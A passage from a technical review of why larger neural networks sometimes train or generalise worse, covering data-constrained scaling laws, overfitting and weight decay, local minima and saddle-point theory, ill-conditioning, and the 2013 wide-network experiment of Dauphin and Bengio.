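The fit is uncertain because it has three constants and only four points, and Kim and colleagues call the asymptotes rough estimates. Repeating the runs with other random seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02. The original 1.4-billion-parameter model was also unusually shallow, with 16 layers against 24 in the 600-million model, so its poor result might have come partly from its shape. The team later trained models of 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters with consistent proportions. These also overfitted without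 strong weight decay, but with it their losses came within 0.01 of the fitted law.

The loss floor depends on the training method as well as the data. With the same 200 million tokens, averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models already gave a loss below 3.43. Kim and colleagues estimate that the floor drops to 3.17 as both the number of models and their size grow without limit.

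Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting into the scaling formula itself. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and P sets the strength of overfitting. With a single epoch, R is zero and the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. With repetition, the last term grows with N while A/N^a shrinks, so loss falls with size, reaches a minimum and then rises. An earlier formula, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, could not describe this rise, and its fit left out most of the runs that had overfitted.

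Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. If a is near 0.35, this reduction makes the model size with the lowest loss about 2.4 times larger. In this formula, after a fixed increase in weight decay, loss starts rising at a larger size, but it still rises. Kim and colleagues got loss to fall steadily with size by increasing weight decay as models grew. When they instead used the smallest model's best weight decay at every size, loss no longer fell steadily.

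Repeating data can do more harm than adding parameters. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed computing budget, the full version of Lovelace's formula gives an optimum of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated tokens as new, gives 700 million parameters and ten epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had a loss about 0.14 lower. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports that better regularisation improves scaling on repeated text.

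### Does size act like extra training time?

In *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, Boopathy and Fiete (2024) offer an explanation for why error sometimes rises beyond the threshold, rather than falling as in the usual account of double descent. In gradient descent, each parameter moves the network's output a little, so a network with more parameters changes faster at the same learning rate. They proved that, in a simplified model, the learned function depends approximately only on p × t, the number of parameters times the training time, so doubling the number of parameters has about the same effect as training for twice as long.

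They replace t with p × t in a formula much like Advani and Saxe's. Error then rises with network size if the network learns the useful patterns before the noise, because a larger network learns more of the noise in the same number of epochs. If the network learns the noise first, error rises and then falls, which produces double descent.

Boopathy and Fiete tested the idea on three image collections. Wider networks started to generalise after fewer epochs, but the trade-off between size and training time was close to proportional only when they replaced the parameter count with its cube root, a choice they support with a heuristic argument. Eight times as many parameters then count as twice the training time. Larger networks also needed less data to generalise, label noise harmed networks of all sizes beyond a certain point, and on two of the collections error fell and then rose as size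 grew. They take these three results as evidence against the conventional account. But that account assumes training to convergence, and their networks had a fixed training budget, so the results mainly show that it does not cover short runs.

If the equivalence holds and error depends only on p × t, networks of all sizes should pass through the same sequence of errors at different speeds and reach the same lowest error. Advani and Saxe's simulations contradict this, because larger networks reached lower error when each network was stopped at its best time. The CIFAR-100 ResNets also contradict it, since their best error still rose and fell with width. This is weaker evidence because those runs used the optimiser Adam, and Boopathy and Fiete found that the equivalence fails with Adam. Size may well speed up the fitting of noise, but it also changes what a network can learn.

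Error can also rise with model size when training is complete. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that with enough label noise, error rises again in very wide networks after the second descent. They call this the final ascent and saw it with as little as 20% label noise. Their theory uses a linear model solved exactly, so its results do not depend on training time. More data weakened the effect but, to their surprise, a stronger L2 penalty increased it.

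Their formula for the variance due to noise suggests why. With almost no penalty, this variance climbs until the width equals the number of input dimensions and then stays level. With a fixed penalty of moderate strength (1 in their units), it is only 21% of that level at the same width, but 81% at ten times the width and 98% at a hundred times. The penalty suppresses noise well in narrow networks, but its effect gradually disappears as they widen. Error therefore rises with width because the penalty lowers it in intermediate networks without raising it in the widest.

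This also explains why results seem to conflict on whether regularisation removes the rise. Xue and colleagues kept the penalty fixed as width grew. The rise disappeared in the 2020 proof and in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, where the penalty was adjusted for each size.

### How to recognise this cause

When limited data make test error rise with size, the larger networks have low training error and the gap between training and test error widens, as in Lab A's results in the invented example. The comparison requires training every network for the same number of epochs. In Kim's runs at the usual weight decay, training loss varied erratically with size because the larger models had trained for four epochs and the smaller ones for eight. When every model trained for four, training loss fell steadily with size, while loss on unseen text still rose.

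If overfitting is the cause, more data should narrow the gap, and so should tuning weight decay separately for each network size. One failed attempt does not rule overfitting out, because extra data can move the peak in test error to the size of the network being tested, and using the same weight decay for all sizes may only shift the rise in test error to larger networks. When no more data are available, a useful test is to average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. A large improvement means that much of the error was variance.

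## Local minima and whether larger networks get trapped in them

When a large network ends with a higher training error than a small one, as in Lab B of the invented example, training has failed to find weights that would have done better. The oldest explanation is that gradient descent got stuck in a bad local minimum. This could explain a stall that affects only the largest networks only if bad minima became a greater danger as networks grew. Most theory and experiments suggest the opposite, although the strongest proofs cover only simple networks with more parameters than training examples.

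### Local and global minima

The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. A local minimum is a setting that no small change improves, and a global minimum is one with the lowest possible loss. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, and the slope is zero at both kinds of minimum.

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A bowl is convex, and every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. Network losses are not convex. For example, a chain of two weights with no activation function has output v × w × x. With a single training example, whose input and target are both 1, the loss is (vw − 1)². This is zero at v = w = 1 and at v = w = −1, but 1 at the midpoint, v = w = 0, so the loss rises between two perfect solutions.

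A non-convex surface can have bad local minima, but this one has none. The slope is zero only at the perfect solutions and at the midpoint. The midpoint is a saddle point, because the loss falls from there if both weights move in the same direction.

### A unit that never switches on

ReLU units can trap training at a poor solution. Suppose a network with one ReLU unit has the output c + v × ReLU(wx + b), and the training examples are x = 1 with target 1 and x = 2 with target 2. If training starts at w = −1, b = 0 and v = 1, wx + b is negative on both examples, so the unit outputs zero. Small changes to w and b leave its output at zero, and v multiplies that zero, so the error has zero slope with respect to w, b and v. Training therefore changes only c, which settles at 1.5, the average target, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Setting w = v = 1 and b = c = 0 would fit both examples perfectly.

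Adding a second unit that is active on both examples means gradient descent can reach zero error even if the first unit stays dead. The error changes with the second unit's weights, and together with c this unit can produce any straight line.

In *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) proved the general version for regression with ReLU networks of any depth. If every unit in some layer is inactive on every example, the network outputs a constant, and training can only move that constant to the average target. If the first layer has at least three units, better weights exist whenever some input's average target differs from the overall average.

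This trap becomes less likely as layers widen. If each of m units had a one-half chance of being inactive on every example, independently of the others, all of them would be inactive with probability 2^(−m), which is about one in a thousand for ten units and about one in 10^15 for fifty. For most random starts, the chance that a unit is inactive on every example is far below one half. If the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero and a unit has no bias, it is inactive on each example with probability one half, and on all of 100 examples with probability 2^(−100). The risk is higher when all inputs are positive, as raw pixel values are. It also rises when one oversized training step switches off many units together, because the failures are then not independent.

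### Oversized networks in 1996

Lawrence and colleagues tested the view, common at the time, that local minima hardly matter in practice. They generated data with a network of 10 hidden units, its weights drawn at random between −1 and 1, and trained networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on that data, updating the weights after each example. None fit the data perfectly, although 10 hidden units are enough to do so. The 40-unit networks came closest on average.

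The shortfalls were small with 2,000 examples, where the normalised training errors were below about 0.0025 and always predicting the average would score about 1. With 20,000 examples, 40 units again gave the lowest average error, but the gap shrank when Lawrence and colleagues compared the best of the ten runs at each size. This suggests that the small networks had good solutions that fewer random starts reached. Lawrence and colleagues expected that with enough restarts the 10-unit networks would fit almost perfectly and the advantage of size would disappear.

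With only 200 examples, training error was lowest at 50 units and test error at 30, but test error was high at every size. Networks with 5 to 9 units did worse than those with 10, so shrinking the network did not make up for the lack of data.

They found a similar pattern in a face-recognition task with 50 training photographs of ten people. Among networks with 6 to 14 hidden units, the one with 14 had the lowest test error, even though it had 18,210 weights, or 364 per training photograph. Training all the networks for twice as long changed little, so too little training alone does not explain the smaller networks' higher error.

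The error also depended on the target function. When Lawrence and colleagues drew the weights of the network that generated it from a range up to ten times wider, the trained networks ended with much higher errors, although a perfect fit was still possible. Their units used tanh, an S-shaped activation whose slope is nearly zero for large positive or negative inputs. Large weights push units into these flat regions.

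This last result shows why the experiment is weak evidence about local minima in the strict sense. Lawrence and colleagues looked for the best solution within a practical time limit and did not check whether a run had ended at a true minimum or on a gentle slope.

### Bad minima that certainly exist

Świrszcz and colleagues built small datasets on which the obstacle is provably a local minimum. One has five examples, with inputs 5, 4, 3, 1 and −1 and targets 2, 1, 0, −3 and 3. A network with one ReLU unit can compute ReLU(x − 3), which fits the first three examples exactly and outputs zero for the other two, for a total squared error of 9 + 9 = 18. Raising or lowering the whole output reduces the error on one of those two and increases it on the other. ReLU(−7x − 4) has a lower total error, 14, because it fits the last example. But to reach it, the unit's input weight would have to change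 from positive to negative, which would worsen the fit to the first three examples before improving the fit to the last.

In another of their examples, the network gets trapped with two of its three units fitting a part of the data that needs only one. The remaining unit cannot fit the more complicated part alone.

It was harder to find data that would trap networks of sigmoid units. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units and nine parameters, Świrszcz and colleagues had to choose the weights first, then adjust the data points by gradient descent until those weights were a local minimum. On the resulting ten points, the network can get stuck at 40% accuracy, although other weights give 80%.

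They also measured how often training succeeds on a four-point classification problem, a distorted version of the "exclusive or" task. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Hidden units | ReLU, gradient descent | ReLU, Adam | Sigmoid, gradient descent | Sigmoid, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
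| 5 | 68% | 51% | 100% | 27% |
| 6 | 69% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| 7 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

Wider networks succeeded more often in almost every comparison. For ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, the failure rate fell from 84% with two units to 14% with seven, a much slower decline than halving with each added unit. Restarting training can substitute for widening. If each run of the two-unit network succeeds 16% of the time, at least one of ten runs succeeds about 83% of the time.

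The sigmoid columns show that the outcome depends on the optimiser as well as the loss surface. With the same dataset and the same three-unit network, gradient descent always succeeded and Adam never did.

Bad minima also exist in networks larger than these tiny examples. Christof and Kowalczyk (2023), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved that they exist for networks of any depth with at least two units in each hidden layer, if part of the activation function's graph is a straight line. ReLU and most of its relatives meet this condition. The only condition on the target is that it is not affine, meaning that no straight line (or flat surface, with several inputs) fits it exactly.

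The construction uses weights that place every example on the straight part of every unit's activation. The whole network then computes an affine function, and still does after any small change to the weights. If that function is the best affine fit to the data, no small change can improve the fit. Showing that better weights always exist elsewhere was harder. Christof and Kowalczyk derived this from the theorem that sufficiently wide networks can approximate any continuous function.

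Such minima form large continuous families. In a network with N parameters and d inputs, such a family has at least N − d − 1 dimensions, which is 200 for a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 221 parameters. Christof and Kowalczyk add that, for squared error, the loss at such minima can be arbitrarily far above the lowest possible loss, and that penalising large weights does not in general remove these minima.

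An experimenter can check for this trap because a network caught in it has exactly the training loss of the best affine fit or, if a whole layer is dead, of the best constant. Both losses are easy to calculate separately. If a large network has stalled at a clearly lower loss, something else is the cause.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, use a counting argument to support the claim that making a network larger removes bad local minima. They consider a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m units and a single output, trained with squared error on n examples. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative totals by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero.

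At a minimum where the loss is smooth, the slope for each of the d × m first-layer weights is zero. Each of these slopes is a weighted sum of the network's errors on the n examples, so there are dm equations for n unknown errors. If n of the equations are independent, the only solution is that every error is zero. The condition is therefore

n ≤ d × m

or at least as many first-layer weights as training examples. For 50,000 images with 3,072 inputs each, 17 hidden units are enough.

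The argument can fail if the equations are not independent. In Christof and Kowalczyk's trap, every unit treats all the examples alike, so at most d of the equations are independent and large errors can remain. Soudry and Carmon exclude such cases by multiplying each unit's output on each example by a random factor, and the theorem holds for almost every choice of these factors. The factors resemble dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units.

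Soudry later criticised this technique in a paper with Hoffer. Very small random factors can hardly change the loss at a bad minimum, so the minimum cannot simply vanish. Either it must move to a point where the loss is not smooth, or the weights must go to infinity, and the theorem covers neither case.

Soudry and Carmon's experiments used ordinary ReLU units and no random factors. Networks with one hidden layer reached zero training error at about the predicted size, both on random data and on subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The prediction was less exact for two hidden layers. Their theorem for deeper networks is also weaker, because it treats all but the last two layers of weights as fixed.

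Many image classifiers easily meet the size condition. AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, had about 17 million weights in the relevant layer and 1.2 million training images. Large language models often fail to meet it because, at the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, they have far more tokens to predict than weights. Arguments that need more weights than examples do not apply in that case.

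### How much of the weight space is dangerous

In *Exponentially Vanishing Sub-Optimal Local Minima in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Soudry and Hoffer (2017) dropped the random factors and accepted that bad minima exist. They divided the space of first-layer weights into regions according to which units are active on which examples. Within a region, all smooth local minima have the same errors. They defined a region's volume as the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in it, and compared the total volume of the regions containing bad minima with that of the regions containing perfect solutions.

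They proved that the volume of the regions containing bad minima, relative to those containing good ones, shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. A minimum is bad if it misclassifies more than a fixed fraction of the training examples. The proof requires normally distributed inputs, one hidden layer, a single output, and more than about n × (log n)^4 parameters for n examples. Real images are not normally distributed, although researchers often transform them to remove correlations. The factor (log n)^4 becomes negligible relative to n in the limit of infinite data, but for 50,000 examples it is about 14,000.

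Training worked with far fewer parameters than the proof requires. Soudry and Hoffer divided the categories in standard image datasets into two groups and trained ReLU networks with about one parameter per image to tell the groups apart.

| Images | Number of images | Hidden units | Training images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 89 | 0% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 16 | 0% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 1.28 million | 105 | 0.1% |

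Training can still reach the region even if its volume is small, because weights that start elsewhere can move into it. Soudry and Hoffer note that bad minima could have very large basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which gradient descent leads to them. Ruling this out requires a proof about the training process itself.

### Following gradient descent in a very wide network

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, gave such a proof for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared error. In the main version, only the first layer learns and the output weights stay fixed at random signs. Instead of following the weights, they followed the predictions. Write u for the list of the network's predictions on the n training examples and y for the targets. With very small steps, the predictions change at the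 rate

du/dt = H × (y − u)

where H is a table of n × n numbers. The entry for examples i and j is the product xᵢ · xⱼ, which measures how similar the two inputs are, times the fraction of hidden units active on both. It determines how strongly an error on one example changes the prediction for the other.

Two small cases show what H does. If two inputs of length 1 are perpendicular, their product is zero, so neither affects the other. About half the units are active on each, so each error shrinks roughly like e^(−t/2). If the two inputs are identical but have different targets, every update moves both predictions by the same amount, so the network can never learn the difference between the targets. The proof therefore assumes that no two inputs are parallel. Then λ, the smallest eigenvalue of H in an infinitely wide network, is above zero. λ is the slowest rate at which any combination of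 errors shrinks.

Training could still stall if H changed enough for its smallest eigenvalue to drop to zero. With m hidden units, each unit's weights stay within a distance proportional to 1/√m of their starting values, because the change in the network's output is spread across many units. In a wide enough network, so few units switch on or off that H hardly changes. Its smallest eigenvalue therefore stays above λ/2, and the training loss falls exponentially to zero.

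The required width grows as n⁶/λ⁴, which for n = 1,000 examples means at least 10^18 units, up to a constant factor. Du and colleagues expected better mathematics to lower this figure. In their simulations with 1,000 random inputs and random targets, wider networks converged faster, and their weights stayed closer to their starting values.

The proof covers only training loss. It also applies to random targets, which no network can predict on new data, so it does not show that a wide network will have a low test error. If the learning rate is small enough, however, it does show that a network of this kind and width will not get trapped before it fits its training examples.

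### An analogy with disordered magnets

Another argument suggests that large networks have many local minima, but that nearly all of them have a loss close to the global minimum. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, compared the loss of a ReLU network with the energy of a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. Physicists and mathematicians had already worked out that in a large spin glass, almost all local minima lie in a narrow band of energies just above the global minimum, and the number above the band shrinks exponentially with the system's size. At higher energies, points of zero slope are nearly always saddle points, with many directions that lead down.

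To transfer this result, Choromanska and colleagues had to simplify the network heavily, using assumptions they call "possibly unrealistic". They write the network's output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, and they treat the input values on different paths as independent random numbers. In a network with 25 hidden units and one output, each input has the same value on all 25 of its paths, so this assumption is false. They also assume that whether a path is active does not depend on the input, that most weights are redundant, and that the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

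Their experiments are easier to accept. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on small images of digits. Test loss varied widely between random starts in the smallest networks but little in the largest, even after rescaling to allow for the largest networks' lower average. An unlucky start therefore mattered less as networks grew. The correlation between training and test loss also fell, from 0.76 to 0.41, so finding the lowest possible training loss became less useful for lowering test loss.

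This gives experimenters another way to test for bad minima. If a large network stalls because of unlucky initialisation, the final loss should vary widely between repeated runs. If every run ends at the same high loss, a shared cause such as the learning rate is more likely. The exception is the trap at the best affine or constant fit, because runs caught there also end at the same loss.

The spin-glass model's prediction that reaching the global minimum takes exponentially long does not hold for networks with more parameters than examples. In the model, it takes this long because the barriers between an ordinary minimum and the global one grow in proportion to network size. Soudry and Hoffer trained networks with about five parameters per example on random data, and in every run the mean squared error fell below 10^(−7), which is practically the global minimum.

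### Why both kinds of proof can be right

Christof and Kowalczyk show that bad minima exist at any width, and Du and colleagues show that gradient descent in a very wide network almost certainly reaches zero training loss. Both results can hold for the same network, because the first is about which weight settings exist and the second is about which ones training reaches from a random start. For example, if all the inputs are positive, making every first-layer weight negative switches off every ReLU unit, however many there are. A random start almost never produces that setting in a wide network, and Du's theorem allows for a small probability of failure.

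Bad minima in wide networks can also have a way out. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) constructs examples by copying units, much as Net2Net does to enlarge trained networks. The construction starts with a small sigmoid network at a bad local minimum, duplicates a hidden unit, and divides its outgoing weight between the two copies. The enlarged network computes the same function for any division that adds up to the original weight. Under a condition on the curvature, it is also at a local minimum if both shares are positive, such as 0.3 and 0.7. Repeating the step gives bad minima in networks of any width, so enlarging a trained network by copying units can leave the larger network at a bad minimum too.

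If the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, however, the function and the loss are unchanged, but the point is a saddle, from which the loss can fall. The shares can move gradually from one division to the other without changing the loss. The surface x²(1 − y²) has the same property. Its height is zero everywhere on the line x = 0. Where y is between −1 and 1, the surface rises on both sides of the line, so every point on that part of the line is a local minimum. At y = 2 the height is −3x², so the surface falls on both sides.

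Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that in some very wide networks, there is a point arbitrarily close to any weight setting, including a bad local minimum, from which a path leads to a global minimum and along which the error never increases. The result applies to networks with sigmoid-like units, squared error, a hidden layer with more units than there are training examples, and no later layer wider than the one before it. Few practical networks have a hidden layer that wide.

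Plain gradient descent may still stop at such a minimum, because the slope there is zero and nothing moves the weights along the flat direction. Randomness in the updates can move them along it. Petzka and Sminchisescu conclude that a proof that training succeeds cannot rely on the shape of the loss surface alone, but must also use the starting weights, the randomness of training or the nature of the data. Du's proof uses the starting weights and the assumption about parallel inputs.

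### Paths between separate solutions

Given such exits, the solutions found by separate runs may not lie in separate valleys. Freeman and Bruna, whose work Petzka and Sminchisescu summarise, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and measured how far the loss must rise along a path between two weight settings. This rise disappears as the number of surplus parameters grows. Any two settings with a loss below some level are then joined by a path that stays below that level.

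Such a path usually has to bend. The chain of two weights at the start of this section has perfect solutions at v = w = 1 and v = w = −1, and the straight line between them crosses a point with a loss of 1. Curved paths must climb too, because the product vw passes through zero when one of the weights changes sign. Adding a second chain makes the output (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)x and removes the need to climb. The product v₂w₂ can rise from 0 to 1 while v₁w₁ falls from 1 to 0, keeping their sum at 1. The first chain's weights can then change sign while their product stays at 0, after which v₁w₁ can return to 1 as v₂w₂ falls back to 0.

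Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe found similar evidence in experiments cited by Soudry and Carmon and also by Świrszcz and colleagues. Along a straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights, the loss usually fell steadily, with no barrier. This is weaker evidence than a path between two solutions, because each line covers only a single training run that had already succeeded.

Connected solutions make a wide network less likely to get trapped behind a high loss barrier, but training can still be slow. A path along which the loss never rises can be long, winding and almost flat, and gradient descent may need far more steps to follow it than the experimenter allows.

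## Saddle points, flat regions and ill-conditioned valleys

Gradient descent slows down wherever the slope is small, so training can stop improving near a saddle point or along the bottom of a long valley, as well as near a minimum. All three look flat on a plot of loss against training steps, and telling them apart requires second derivatives.

### The Hessian

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. For a network with N parameters, the Hessian is the N × N table of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of parameters. A network with 221 parameters has a Hessian with 48,841 entries. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10^18 entries, so researchers study it only indirectly.

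The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along N perpendicular directions. At a critical point, where the slope is zero, they usually determine the point's type. The point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some are negative. If any are zero, the eigenvalues may not be enough to determine the type.

The two-weight loss (vw − 1)² has a saddle at v = w = 0, where the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −2 in the other two entries. If both weights change by equal amounts, the curvature is −2 when they move in the same direction and +2 when they move in opposite directions.

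Gradient descent escapes saddles, but sometimes slowly. Close to the saddle, a displacement d along a direction with curvature λ becomes (1 − ηλ)d after one step, where η is the learning rate, so the displacement grows if λ is negative. With η = 0.01 and a curvature of −2, it grows by 2% per step and takes about 580 steps to go from one-millionth to one-tenth. With a curvature of −0.01, the same growth takes about 115,000 steps. The plateau lasts longer when the downward curvature is weaker or training comes closer to the saddle.

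### The case for saddles in large networks

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points, not bad local minima, slow the training of large networks. They built on work by the physicists Bray and Dean on random smooth functions of many variables. Bray and Dean compared the height of the function at each critical point with the fraction of curvatures there that are negative. When these two quantities are plotted against each other for a function of many variables, nearly all critical points lie close to a single rising curve. Higher points therefore have more downward directions, and minima occur almost only near the lowest level, as in the spin-glass model.

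If an independent fair coin toss decided the sign of each curvature, all N would be positive with probability 2^(−N), which is one in four for two weights and about 3 in 10^67 for 221. The odds also depend on the height of the function. Near the global minimum, all curvatures are positive. Higher up, more of them are negative and more are close to zero, which produces plateaus around the saddles.

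The signs of the curvatures in a network are not independent coin tosses, which weakens the argument. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to split the Hessian into two parts. The Gauss-Newton part comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and it is never negative for squared error or the usual classification loss. The residual part comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights, multiplied by how strongly the loss depends on each output. All negative curvature therefore comes from the residual part, which vanishes when the network fits every target exactly.

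In the two-weight example, the Gauss-Newton part is zero at v = w = 0, so the curvatures of −2 and +2 come from the residual part. At the perfect solution v = w = 1, the residual part is zero and the curvatures are 4 and 0. This gives a reason to expect more downward directions at high loss than at low loss, as Dauphin and colleagues did, but it doesn't imply that high-loss minima are exponentially rare. Christof and Kowalczyk constructed bad minima where a ReLU network computes the best straight-line fit. These minima exist at any width and have no counterpart in a random function.

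Dauphin and colleagues also looked for the rising curve in real networks. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on reduced versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and searched for critical points with Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature λ. At a displacement d from a critical point the slope is λd, so the Newton step is −d, which leads to the critical point whether λ is positive or negative. The method is therefore useful for finding saddles but bad for training, because it moves towards them. The points they found lay along a rising curve, and a large share of the curvatures were close to zero. For training, they proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead, which reverses the step in directions where the surface curves downwards.

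*Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions* (Frye, 2020) cast doubt on these measurements. Frye tried to extend them to larger networks, but the slope at the supposed critical points did not fall to zero. The search methods worked on a linear network whose critical points mathematicians had derived in the 1980s. On nonlinear networks, they usually ended at what Frye calls gradient-flat points, where the slope is nonzero but stays constant, to a first approximation, as the weights move along it.

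The function x³ + x shows how this misleads a search. Its slope, 3x² + 1, is never below 1, so it has no critical points. A program that looks for the smallest slope stops at x = 0, where the curvature is zero, but gradient descent would continue downhill. Frye concludes that the points in the 2014 paper appear to be of this kind and that that paper's famous result needs "an asterisk".

The better evidence for saddles comes from simpler models. Dauphin and colleagues cite a 1989 proof that networks with one linear hidden layer have saddles but no bad local minima. They also cite a 1995 analysis of networks learning to imitate another network. Early in training, the hidden units all compute nearly the same function, and the loss stays level until they begin to differ along a direction of negative curvature. Such plateaus end, so they can explain a high final loss only if the training run is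 too short.

### A valley that is steep across and flat along

No saddle is needed for training to become very slow. Take a loss with two weights,

loss = 50x² + 0.005y²

which has a curvature of 100 in the x direction and 0.01 in the y direction. It is convex, and its only critical point is the minimum at zero. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − 0.01η.

With a learning rate of 0.01, x reaches zero in a single step, but y shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 23,000 steps to shrink tenfold. Even with a learning rate just below 0.02, y still takes more than 11,000 steps. Above 0.02, each step overshoots x = 0 and lands farther from it than before. At 0.021, the magnitude of x grows tenfold about every 24 steps.

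Suppose training starts at x = 1 and y = 100, where the loss is 100. After one step the loss is 50, and after 1,000 steps it is about 41 and falling by 0.02% per step. It would fall to about 0.5 after 23,000 steps, even though the curve looks as if it has settled at 1,000. Such unequal curvature is called ill-conditioning, and the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 10,000, measures its severity. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, would reach the minimum in one step.

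Real networks have uneven curvature too. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) measured how quickly the slope changes along the training path of NanoGPT, a small language model, and found large differences between layers. With plain gradient descent, the layer with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for every layer.

Widening a network can make its conditioning worse. Suppose a network has m sigmoid units whose outputs vary independently around one half with variance s², and only their outgoing weights are trained, with half the squared error as the loss. When all these weights rise equally, their effects add up, and the curvature in that direction is m/4 + s². In every direction perpendicular to it, the curvature is s². Going from 1,000 units to 15,000 therefore makes the largest curvature about 15 times larger and leaves the rest unchanged.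 The largest stable learning rate falls about 15-fold, which slows progress in the other directions by the same factor.

### The 2013 experiment with wide networks

In *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, Dauphin and Bengio (2013) asked whether an optimisation problem of this sort prevents larger networks from using their extra units. Coates and colleagues had earlier found that several neural-network methods soon stopped gaining from added capacity, while k-means, a much simpler clustering method, kept improving.

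The experiments used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories from the 2010 ImageNet competition. The organisers had already described each image by standard local features, grouped into a vocabulary of 1,000 "visual words", and the networks received these descriptions instead of the pixels. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 7,000, 10,000 or 15,000 sigmoid units. If the input was one number per visual word, the networks had from 2 million to 30 million parameters.

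Dauphin and Bengio trained networks of every size with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept whichever rate gave the lower training error. They cut the learning rate by 5% whenever training error rose after an epoch. They used no regularisation because they wanted to know how well the networks could fit the training set. Each run lasted 300 epochs and took between 10 and 28 hours.

Training error fell as the networks grew, but the number of errors removed per added unit dropped by a factor of ten between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Beyond 5,000 units, each added unit removed less than one training error. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 units therefore corrected fewer than 10,000 of the 1.2 million images, or about 0.8%. The learning curves of the networks with more than 5,000 units all converged towards the same point.

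Correcting one error per added unit is a low standard, because a new unit could in principle respond to a single misclassified image and correct it while the rest of the network stayed the same. This extends the argument about copying a small network into a large one, and it implies that better weights existed than those training found. It assumes that a single unit can separate one image from all the others, which is plausible with 1,000 features, but Dauphin and Bengio did not check this. The number of errors corrected per added unit would also have to fall if the networks had few errors left, but they describe the networks as still underfitting.

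They offered two explanations. Adding units may increase the interactions between them and make the Hessian ill-conditioned, or larger networks may have more local minima to get caught in. They tested neither explanation and called for experiments to distinguish them. Ill-conditioning fits better with later findings that wider networks generally escape bad minima more easily. Unlucky initialisations would also tend to scatter the final errors, but these curves came together.

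But the training settings could also have produced the result. The search covered only two learning rates, a factor of ten apart, so the best value for 15,000 units could have been between or outside them. The rule for cutting the learning rate may also have hurt training. After 45 cuts of 5%, the rate is a tenth of its starting value, and after 90, a hundredth. If a network's training error fluctuated from epoch to epoch, its steps would soon become tiny, and its error curve would flatten whatever the shape of the loss surface.

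The fixed number of epochs matters for the same reason. Dauphin and Bengio judged from the curves that 300 epochs were enough for convergence, but the loss in the two-weight valley also looks settled long before it is. They say that the networks failed to beat the standard "for the given number of training iterations". The experiment is good evidence that plain gradient descent, used in a way that was normal in 2013, wasted most of the added units. It does not rule out that a longer run, a finer search for the learning rate or another optimiser could have lowered the error.

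### Points that only look like minima

The weights can keep moving even after the loss has really stopped falling. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) trained an image classifier with 819,557 parameters on MNIST for 200 epochs and recorded its weights during training. Every run reached zero training error by epoch 100, yet the weights kept moving long distances through a flat region. When copies of a partly trained network then saw the same images in different orders, their weights ended up far apart.

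Lipton used weight decay and dropout, both of which can keep weights moving after the network stops making errors. The task was also easy enough for the network to fit perfectly. Lipton notes that on harder data, where the loss cannot get close to zero, the weights might reach a critical point. The experiment shows that weights can keep moving while the loss curve is flat, but it provides little evidence about networks that stall at a high loss.

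Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found a different structure that is easy to mistake for a minimum. Along these channels, the incoming weights of two hidden units become increasingly similar, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. If two units have outgoing weights of +500 and −500 and incoming weights that differ by 0.002, their combined output is 500 times the small difference between their activations, which is close to the derivative of the activation function. Halving the difference in incoming weights and doubling the outgoing weights brings the output closer to that derivative. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but extremely slowly, and the best solution lies at infinity.

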